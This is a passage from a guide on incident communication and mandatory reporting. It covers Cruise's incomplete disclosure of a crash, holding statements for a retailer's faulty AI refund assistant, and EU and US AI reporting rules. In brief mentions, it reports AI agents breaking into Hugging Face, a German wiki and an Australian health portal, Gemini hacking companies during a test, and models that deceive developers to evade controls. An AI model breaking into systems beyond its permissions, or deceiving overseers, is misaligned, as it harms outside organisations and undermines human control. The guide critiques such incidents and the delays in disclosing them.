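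| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a meeting that discusses it | |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it | They keep the original statement. Staff give reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff have prepared an answer in case NHTSA asks about the movement | The video keeps cutting out, and nobody mentions the dragging. NHTSA receives the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
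| 11:30 a.m. | | The same happens with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which later says it never saw the end of the video |
| 12:30 p.m. | | A call to the utilities regulator leaves out the dragging |
| 2:37 p.m. | | The first written report to NHTSA leaves it out too |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City transport, police and fire officials see the full video without interruption. They ask whether the car moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise says yes |

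Until 3:45 a.m., Cruise's mistake was explaining the crash too soon. The people who drafted the "complete stop" line believed it because they mistook the end of a short clip for the end of the event. They could have avoided the error by saying only that the car had hit the woman after the Nissan did, and that they were still collecting data from the car.

From 6:45 a.m. the problem was incomplete disclosure, because senior leaders knew about the dragging and discussed whether to add it to the public statement. One participant recalled the reasoning that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Research on corrections suggests the opposite, since a prompt correction from the original source is most likely to work. Cruise did not remove the false line from its press notes until 13 October.

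Cruise's account of the cause was broadly right, but it explained only the first collision. The Nissan hit the woman first and its driver fled, and the police found that driver most at fault. In its later recall report, Cruise attributed the dragging to its own software, which mistook the car's collision with the woman for a side impact and ordered the car to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise's first explanation drew attention away from the dragging, which had a different cause.

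Cruise's focus on the Nissan was understandable, because early news stories blamed the driverless car and the fire department's statement didn't mention another vehicle. But correcting the press took over the whole response. Before the meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", yet the staff planned to discuss it only if somebody asked. At about 12:40 p.m. engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided there wasn't enough data to justify it, and the chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event. Cruise closed its emergency meeting room that evening.

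Some of the people who briefed officials did not know what their colleagues knew. At the 3:30 p.m. meeting, two of the four Cruise employees were seeing the full video for the first time. The chief legal officer told investigators that he left the 11:30 meeting unaware of the dragging. A one-page incident record that everyone had to read before speaking to outsiders would have prevented this, though it would not have helped with the leaders who knew about the dragging and chose not to disclose it.

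On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about the dragging. Cruise decided not to answer, and the story came out the next day. In its ten-day report to NHTSA, Cruise said there were no updates. After GM pressed for a fuller account, Cruise finally mentioned in its third report, on 3 November, that the car had pulled the woman forward.

The consequences were severe:

- On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. It gave two grounds: the car's behaviour, and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement.
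- Cruise then paused driverless service in every city and recalled 950 driving systems.
- By January 2024 the US Department of Justice and the SEC were also investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.
- Eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left the company.
- Cruise offered the utilities regulator $75,000, and the final settlement in 2024 was $112,500. The same year it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

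The suspension had two grounds, so nobody can tell how much milder it would have been if Cruise had been open from the start. Regulators might still have stopped the cars.

The case also shows that a public statement can become evidence. On the day of the suspension, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. In December the utilities regulator ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. The order cited the post as misleading, because the regulator had waited more than two weeks for a full account. A company's claim about its own openness is as easy to check against the record as a claim about the cause.

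Fortune (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. The firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, it did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish from computer records which video the Department of Motor Vehicles saw. The law professor Smith (2024) notes that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Some employees also recalled colleagues being relieved that the department had not noticed the dragging.

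### The case for speaking early

A company would be wrong to conclude from Cruise's experience that it should say as little as possible. Cruise's early silence about the dragging did more damage than disclosing it at the start probably would have.

Crisis communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation discloses its own bad news first. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), readers rated a company as more credible when it announced its own crisis than when others revealed it, and readers who found the company credible also saw the crisis as less serious. Experiments like this measure opinions of an invented company after a few minutes' reading. They don't show that early disclosure protects anyone from harm, and a company could use it to make a serious failure look minor. But the results suggest that the retailer has little to gain from waiting until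 a customer's complaint reaches a newspaper.

Public-health agencies give similar advice for a different reason. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention teaches officials to be first, be right and be credible, partly because people tend to hold on to what they hear first, which also makes a wrong explanation hard to correct. Officials can warn people quickly without explaining the cause. In an outbreak, for example, they can tell people to boil their water before anyone has found the source of the contamination.

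Microsoft goes further and advises companies to say explicitly what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. It argues that customers and partners can tolerate problems, but not doubt about whether anyone is in control. A company that only repeats "we are investigating" does little to remove that doubt.

This is sensible advice for talks with a regulator, a supplier or a business customer, who can ask questions and will probably remember that the company only suspected a cause. It works less well in a public notice, because "We suspect an outdated document" easily becomes "outdated document blamed" in a headline. A public notice can usually just describe the work: "We are checking the documents the assistant uses and the changes we made on Monday."

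A company can also abuse the advice to withhold the cause by saying "we don't know why yet" to avoid admitting what it does know, such as how many people it has harmed. This advice covers only explanations. When a reporter asks whether the car moved after the impact, or whether the assistant refused more than four people, the company should give the answer it has.

### When to share a suspected cause

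A company should share an unconfirmed suspicion if people can use it to prevent harm and would lose little by acting on it if it turned out to be wrong. Replacing an access token takes a few minutes, so it made sense for Hugging Face to recommend it to all users before knowing who was affected.

Suppose the retailer's engineers think there is a 30% chance that the assistant is mixing up the instructions for two gas heaters. The retailer should warn everyone who asked about either heater that day, because checking a printed manual takes five minutes and a mistake could start a fire. It has less reason to tell customers that it suspects an old returns policy caused the wrong refusals, because they can't act on that suspicion and will keep their receipts whatever the cause is.

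Sometimes only one other organisation can act. If the engineers suspect that the provider changed the model overnight, the retailer should tell the provider immediately and send a few examples, since other companies that rent the same model may also be refusing valid claims. The retailer does not need to tell the public. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July, when it told Hugging Face about the credentials OpenAI staff had found so that they could be replaced. Hugging Face's reply helped OpenAI discover that its own agents were responsible.

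A damaging rumour is another reason to speak. If people wrongly believe that thieves have stolen customers' card numbers, some will cancel their cards needlessly. The company should then say what it has checked and what it found, without replacing the rumour with a new theory. It should also describe its own part in the incident, which Cruise failed to do when it corrected the stories about the Nissan.

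In each of these situations, the company should give its evidence for the suspicion and say when it expects to know more. "We changed the refund instructions on Monday afternoon and the errors began on Tuesday morning. We have not yet tested whether the two are connected" is a fair account of a suspicion. "All the evidence points to Monday's change" is a much stronger claim based on the same facts. Regulators may require a report before the company knows the cause, and the company can use the same wording there.

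### A holding statement for the refund failure

The table shows a holding statement for 11:30 beside a bad version that many companies would be tempted to publish.

| Subject | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Earlier today, a small number of customers experienced a brief issue with refunds." | "Our online assistant has wrongly refused some refunds today. The earliest case we have found was at 9:04 this morning." |
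| What the company has done | "We have now fixed the problem." | "At 10:18 we ordered all refund decisions moved to our staff. We are still checking that this change has worked." |
| What customers should do | Nothing | "If the assistant has refused you a refund today, please keep the item and your receipt. We will count your request from when you first made it. You can call the number below to speak to a member of staff." |
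| Other services | "No other services were affected." | "We do not yet know whether the assistant has given other wrong answers. If you asked it today how to use a gas appliance, please follow the printed manual instead." |
| Cause | "An outdated document caused our AI to apply an old policy." | "We do not yet know why this happened." |
| Ending | "We apologise for any inconvenience." | "We are sorry. We will post an update here at 4 p.m., even if we have nothing new to report." |

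At 11:30 the retailer has no basis for most of the bad version, even though it sounds more confident. Nobody has counted the customers or checked order tracking. The only evidence for an outdated document is one reply that gave a limit of 10 days.

In the version of this case where the switch fails, the most harmful statement would be "We have now fixed the problem." A customer who read it at noon and then got a refusal would reasonably conclude that the refusal was correct. The retailer made nearly the same mistake in the help-page post it had to correct that afternoon. It would be better to say that the lead gave an order and that staff are checking the result, because both are true whether or not the switch worked.

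The promise to count requests from when customers first made them protects anyone who was on day 29 of the 30-day limit. It costs the retailer almost nothing, but the incident lead has to approve it because it is a commitment. The phone call at 14:05 from the customer who had thrown a kettle away shows why the advice to keep the item is worth including, even though it may seem obvious.

The retailer should send the same text to the people who answer its phones and to journalists who ask. A regulator or a business partner may need more detail, but that detail should not contradict the public version. Anyone speaking to an outsider should first read the latest incident record and check that each sentence in their script is still true.

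### Updates and corrections

When customers know what time the next update will come, they have less reason to call every half hour, and the engineers can work for a few hours without interruption. The retailer could follow this schedule, which assumes the switch failed.

| When | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 11:30 | The holding statement |
| Tuesday 13:55, unscheduled | "Our change at 10:18 did not work. The assistant continued to decide refunds until 13:40. If it refused you at any time before then, we will check your request." |
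| Tuesday 16:00 | The period of the failure, the estimate of 50 to 190 wrong refusals, and when staff will finish checking every refusal |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Whether the pause held overnight, and what staff found in the other three jobs |
| When staff finish checking the refusals | A personal message to each customer who was entitled to a refund, with the money |
| Every Friday until the assistant decides refunds again | What engineers have ruled out, what they are still testing and what remains unknown |
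| When the evidence supports a cause | The explanation, the evidence for it and any remaining doubts |

The retailer should publish an unscheduled update if something it has said turns out to be false, if staff find a new danger, or if customers need to do something different. Otherwise it should keep to the promised times. An update with no news can be two sentences long.

A correction should appear where the original claim appeared, and go directly to anyone who received that claim by email or phone. It should say which statement was wrong and give the correct fact. Editing the help page without a notice would leave earlier readers with the false version. Staff should remove the old wording from every script and draft, or someone will copy it into the next reply, as Cruise's press team did for ten days.

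The retailer can explain the incident in stages, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, when it published a short account first and a fuller one later. If the retailer never finds a single cause, it should say so, and tell customers what it changed and how it tested the assistant before letting it decide refunds again.

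## Reports the law requires before the cause is known

The retailer decides when to update its help page, but a report to a regulator can fall due long before an investigation ends. Lawmakers have mostly allowed for this. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act lets a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation supply information in phases.

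Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, even if it doesn't yet know why the system failed. Suppose a hospital's AI tool rates a patient as low risk, a doctor relies on the rating, and the patient becomes dangerously ill. Staff may be able to link the tool to the harm from the patient's notes on the first day, while engineers need weeks to find out why it gave that rating. The European Commission's draft guidance counts indirect harm of this kind, and treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it.

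### The main regimes in December 2026

The first table covers who has to report and what triggers the duty.

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | **Not yet binding in practice**; December 2027 or August 2028 |
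| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system, to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authority | The same serious incidents | **Not yet binding**; same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Provider of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident involving the model | The duty is binding; the code is voluntary |
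| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how personal data is used, to the data protection authority | A security breach that exposes, alters or loses personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Binding |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | A "critical safety incident" | Binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same definition | **Not yet binding**; 1 January 2027 |
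| US crash reporting order | Maker or operator of driverless cars, to NHTSA | A crash with the automated system on, or on shortly before | Binding order, last rewritten in 2025 |

The second covers the clock and the minimum content.

| Regime | Clock starts | Deadline | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | The provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | May be incomplete |
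| Article 26(5) | The deployer identifies the incident | Immediately, which the draft guidance reads as 24 hours | No fixed content |
| Code of practice | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The harm, the events and the model's part in them, as far as known |
| GDPR | The organisation becomes aware | 72 hours where feasible, with reasons for any delay | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken |
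| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use of a model |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo | 72 hours | The same four items |
| US crash reporting order | The company has notice of the crash | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | A standard form, on which "unknown" is a possible answer |

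Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment, which leaves the matter mostly to the states. The state laws cover frontier models, meaning those that took an enormous amount of computing to train, so they reach only a handful of companies. Illinois will add its own 72-hour rule at the start of 2027. The state rules are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

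New York's final law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the four items in a New York report, which a tired engineer could fill in within an hour.

NHTSA's order used to require a first report on a serious crash within a day and an update after ten days, so Cruise filed a ten-day report in 2023. The 2025 version allows five days. NHTSA has amended the order three times since 2021, so an operator should check the current text before relying on last year's procedure.

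### What the delay to the EU rules covers

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the EU AI Act's rules that define a high-risk system but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The reporting duty therefore already applies under the wording of the Act's *Article 113*, which sets the starting dates. However, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the duty starts only with the postponed rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

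The bank's reading fits the structure of the Act better, even if it goes against the wording. A duty on providers of high-risk systems has little to cover until the rules that classify those systems apply. A provider that wants to be safe can report a death anyway. The answer is clearer for deployers, because Article 26 is itself postponed.

The rules won't cover every system after the later dates either. A type of system that was lawfully on the market before the rules apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A company running an old hiring tool could therefore have no duty to report in 2028, even though a competitor with a new one would have to.

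Some products will never come under Article 73. Cars, for example, are excluded because they have their own safety legislation. The Omnibus also removed machinery, and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The Commission had to publish guidance for companies on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft. The figures this section takes from it, such as the 24 hours, could change.

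### What a deployer will have to do

Article 26(5) gives a deployer two duties with different triggers. If the deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. This duty applies even if no one has been injured and the cause is unknown. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the distributor and the authority.

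The duty is to suspend use of "that system", and the Act doesn't directly address whether a company can suspend only one function. For example, a recruitment assistant might both rank applicants and book interviews, and the ranking might turn out to penalise women. The company would have a decent argument that it had suspended the risky system while keeping booking on if it could show that the two functions have separate routes and separate switches, but not if it had only hidden the ranking button.

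The deadlines can also leave a deployer no time to write its report. Under the draft guidance, a deployer has 24 hours to inform the provider, and if the provider does not reply within another 24, the deployer takes over the duty to report. For a disruption of critical infrastructure, the report is due within two days of awareness. A deployer that uses its full 24 hours and gets no reply would inherit the duty as the deadline expires, so it should draft the report while it waits.

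### General-purpose models and the unclear threshold

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal quotes it, and this year's incidents have shown how hard it is to tell what the duty covers. The code of practice sets deadlines in days, but only for incidents with a recognisable harm.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They doubt that OpenAI had to report it, since the attack killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Non-binding Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

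OpenAI has treated other cases inconsistently. It filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that such an event has no obvious reporting deadline. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company.

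Another gap is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it had never released.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company with a decent incident record could answer the first two questions without any theory of the cause.

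### Testing the refund record against each regime

On the record as it stood at 15:10 on Tuesday, the retailer in Dublin owes none of these reports.

| Regime | Does the refund failure trigger it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 73 and 26(5) | No. Deciding kettle refunds isn't a high-risk use | The retailer uses AI to screen job applicants after December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No. The retailer rents its model | Nothing the retailer does; the provider might have to report if its model caused a serious incident |
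| GDPR | No. A wrong refusal is not a breach of security | The assistant shows one customer another's address |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No. The retailer doesn't develop frontier models | Nothing likely |
| US crash reporting order | No | Nothing |

The GDPR entry is the one to worry about, because order tracking is marked "not checked" in the record. Nobody has read those conversations yet, so "no report due" means only that nobody has found a reason to file one.

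If refunds were a high-risk use, the kettle that the customer threw away would meet both of the Commission's draft tests for serious property damage. The owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the loss exceeds the suggested threshold of 5% of the purchase price. A footnote adds that scale and monetary value should generally count too. Regulators presumably don't want a report about one kettle, but the final guidance could say so more plainly. The draft is stricter for fundamental rights, where the interference must be significant and on a large scale.

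The retailer has a legal deadline for a refund, though not for a report. EU consumer law gives people who buy online 14 days from delivery to withdraw from most purchases, and the seller then normally has 14 days to repay them. The kettle customer asked on day 12, so the refusal probably broke this rule regardless of the shop's 30-day policy. If the request counts as a withdrawal, the retailer must repay the customer by 15 December, or later if it is still waiting for the kettle.

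Contracts can also set deadlines. AI Investigations lists insurers' notice clauses and promises to customers among the deadlines to check within the first four hours.

### Filling in the cause

Suppose a reviewer reading the order-tracking conversations on Wednesday finds a reply containing another customer's name and address, and staff confirm it at 10:30 that morning. This is a personal data breach. Unless the retailer can show that the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, it has 72 hours, weekends included, to notify the Irish Data Protection Commission, which gives it until Saturday morning. If the risk to the people affected is high, the retailer must tell them too.

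The form will ask for a cause in some way. A truthful answer could be:

> We have not yet established the cause. The stored conversation shows that the assistant gave one customer another customer's name and address. We do not know whether the fault is in the model, the order database or the software that connects them. The assistant also wrongly refused refunds on 1 December, and we do not know whether the two faults are related. We switched off order tracking at 10:34 and are checking every reply since Monday. We will send the results by 9 December.

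The answer separates what the system is proven to have done from the unproven cause, and it lists where staff are looking without choosing between the possibilities. "Technical error, now resolved" would make two claims nobody has tested. Leaving the field blank would be no better, because a regulator couldn't tell whether the company had no answer or had missed the question.

Some forms offer a list of causes, such as human error or a cyberattack. The retailer should choose "unknown" or "other" and explain the choice in the free-text field. If the form accepts neither, the retailer should pick the least specific option and write that the choice is provisional. If an employee selects "human error" just to get past the screen, the retailer has reported a finding to the regulator and may spend months explaining why its later report contradicts it.

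A company allowed to report in phases may leave out only what it doesn't yet know. Part of Meta's fine in Ireland was for omitting information it could have included in its notification. If the retailer has counted 14 affected customers by Friday, Friday's report should include that number, even though it may rise.

### When an organisation is aware

Most of these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so somebody has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's and how certain it must be.

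The regimes differ on when a company counts as knowing about an incident. Under NHTSA's test, the strictest, a company has notice of a crash once it receives information about it from any source, including a news report or a customer's complaint, whether or not it has verified the facts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers an organisation aware when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation first, if the organisation starts promptly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described the most lenient test in her signing memo. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo, under which the 72 hours for reporting start when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. Under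 the bill that the legislature passed earlier that year, they would also have started once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

The choice of test can move the deadline by more than 72 hours. Suppose a customer writes to the retailer at 11:00 on Tuesday, "I can see somebody else's order", and the message sits unread behind refund complaints until Wednesday at 10:30. Under a strict test, the 72 hours end on Friday at about 11:00. Under the European board's test, they probably end on Saturday, although the regulator may well ask why nobody opened the message for a day. Under a test of formal determination, they might not start until the following week, after a meeting.

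If the reporting deadline runs from a company's determination, the company has a reason to put off making one, and its lawyers can always ask for more analysis without anyone lying. The regulator will receive reports of things that never happened if any unverified complaint starts the clock. That is tolerable for car crashes, which are few and fairly easy to confirm, but it would be much worse for chatbots, where customers report wrong answers all day and are often mistaken. Reasonable belief seems the best available test for AI incidents because it allows an hour of checking but not a month.

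A company's reporting deadline can also depend on another company. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles data for the retailer must tell it of a breach without undue delay, and the European board treats the retailer as aware once it has been told. Article 73 is less clear, because its outer limit runs from the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". If a deployer waits ten days to tell the provider about an incident, those days may therefore count towards the provider's limit. The draft guidance doesn't settle this. It counts all three limits from the provider's awareness, but refers once, without explanation, to the "provider/deployer" becoming aware.

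An incident lead can't settle any of this on the day of the incident. The incident record already holds the time of the first complaint and the time staff confirmed it. The lead should add what staff did between those times, and plan for the earliest deadline a regulator could plausibly defend.

### Whether short deadlines help

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against reporting timelines that don't allow for thorough analysis. The forum is an industry body whose members include companies that would have to report, so it has a stake in how those timelines are set. The concern is still fair, because the people who can describe a failure are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a rushed report can contain an early explanation that later turns out to be wrong.

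OpenAI, by contrast, recently discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked (Fischer and Presta). Neither company can have needed that long to establish that a break-in had happened.

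Separate deadlines for a first notice and a full report would resolve much of this dispute. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already sets them for essential services such as energy. An operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose that when rapid reporting would interfere with containing an AI incident, the company send a simple notice first and a thorough report after it has dealt with the incident. The forum's objection applies mainly to a short deadline for the full report, since the first notice needs only a date and three sentences.

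Arnold and Llerena also identify a problem with the definition of a reportable incident that no deadline can fix. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in four ways, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deciding whether an event meets all of those conditions requires the investigation that the report is supposed to prompt. If a 72-hour limit starts only after that decision, the report could still arrive in the second month after the event. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers, would probably bring earlier reports than cutting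 the deadline from 15 days to three.

There is little evidence on whether quick reports prevent harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no earlier comprehensive analysis of when particular reporting system designs are appropriate. NHTSA changed other parts of its order when it extended the reporting deadline from one day to five, so the effect of the longer deadline is hard to isolate.

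A single leak from a bank's AI system can require separate reports under data protection, financial and cybersecurity rules, each with its own form. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for several of these reports. The law firm White & Case (2026) expects limited benefit, because some overlapping duties would stay outside it and regulators in several countries could still act on the same facts. The proposal would also extend the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and limit the duty to high-risk breaches. Until that change becomes law, the deadline to plan for is still 72 hours.

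### Reporting and information sharing

Telling other developers about a failure does not count as reporting it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often call by the same name.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight by an authority | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies an incident |
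| Direction | Between developers, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Between the company's teams and those affected |

The forum runs a channel where its members share information about model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory reporting. If the retailer sends the provider ten examples of wrong refusals, that is closer to sharing than to mandatory reporting. It may help other shops that rent the same model, but it would not meet the GDPR deadline if the assistant had also leaked an address.

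The forum wants lawmakers to ensure that sharing information with competitors doesn't accidentally trigger a reporting duty. Otherwise, a developer's lawyers might forbid its engineers to warn anyone. But this protection should cover only the act of sharing. If the event itself meets the legal trigger, the company owes a report whether or not it has told its competitors. Its message to them may be the best evidence of when it became aware of the event, so the incident lead should log the time of that message and all others.
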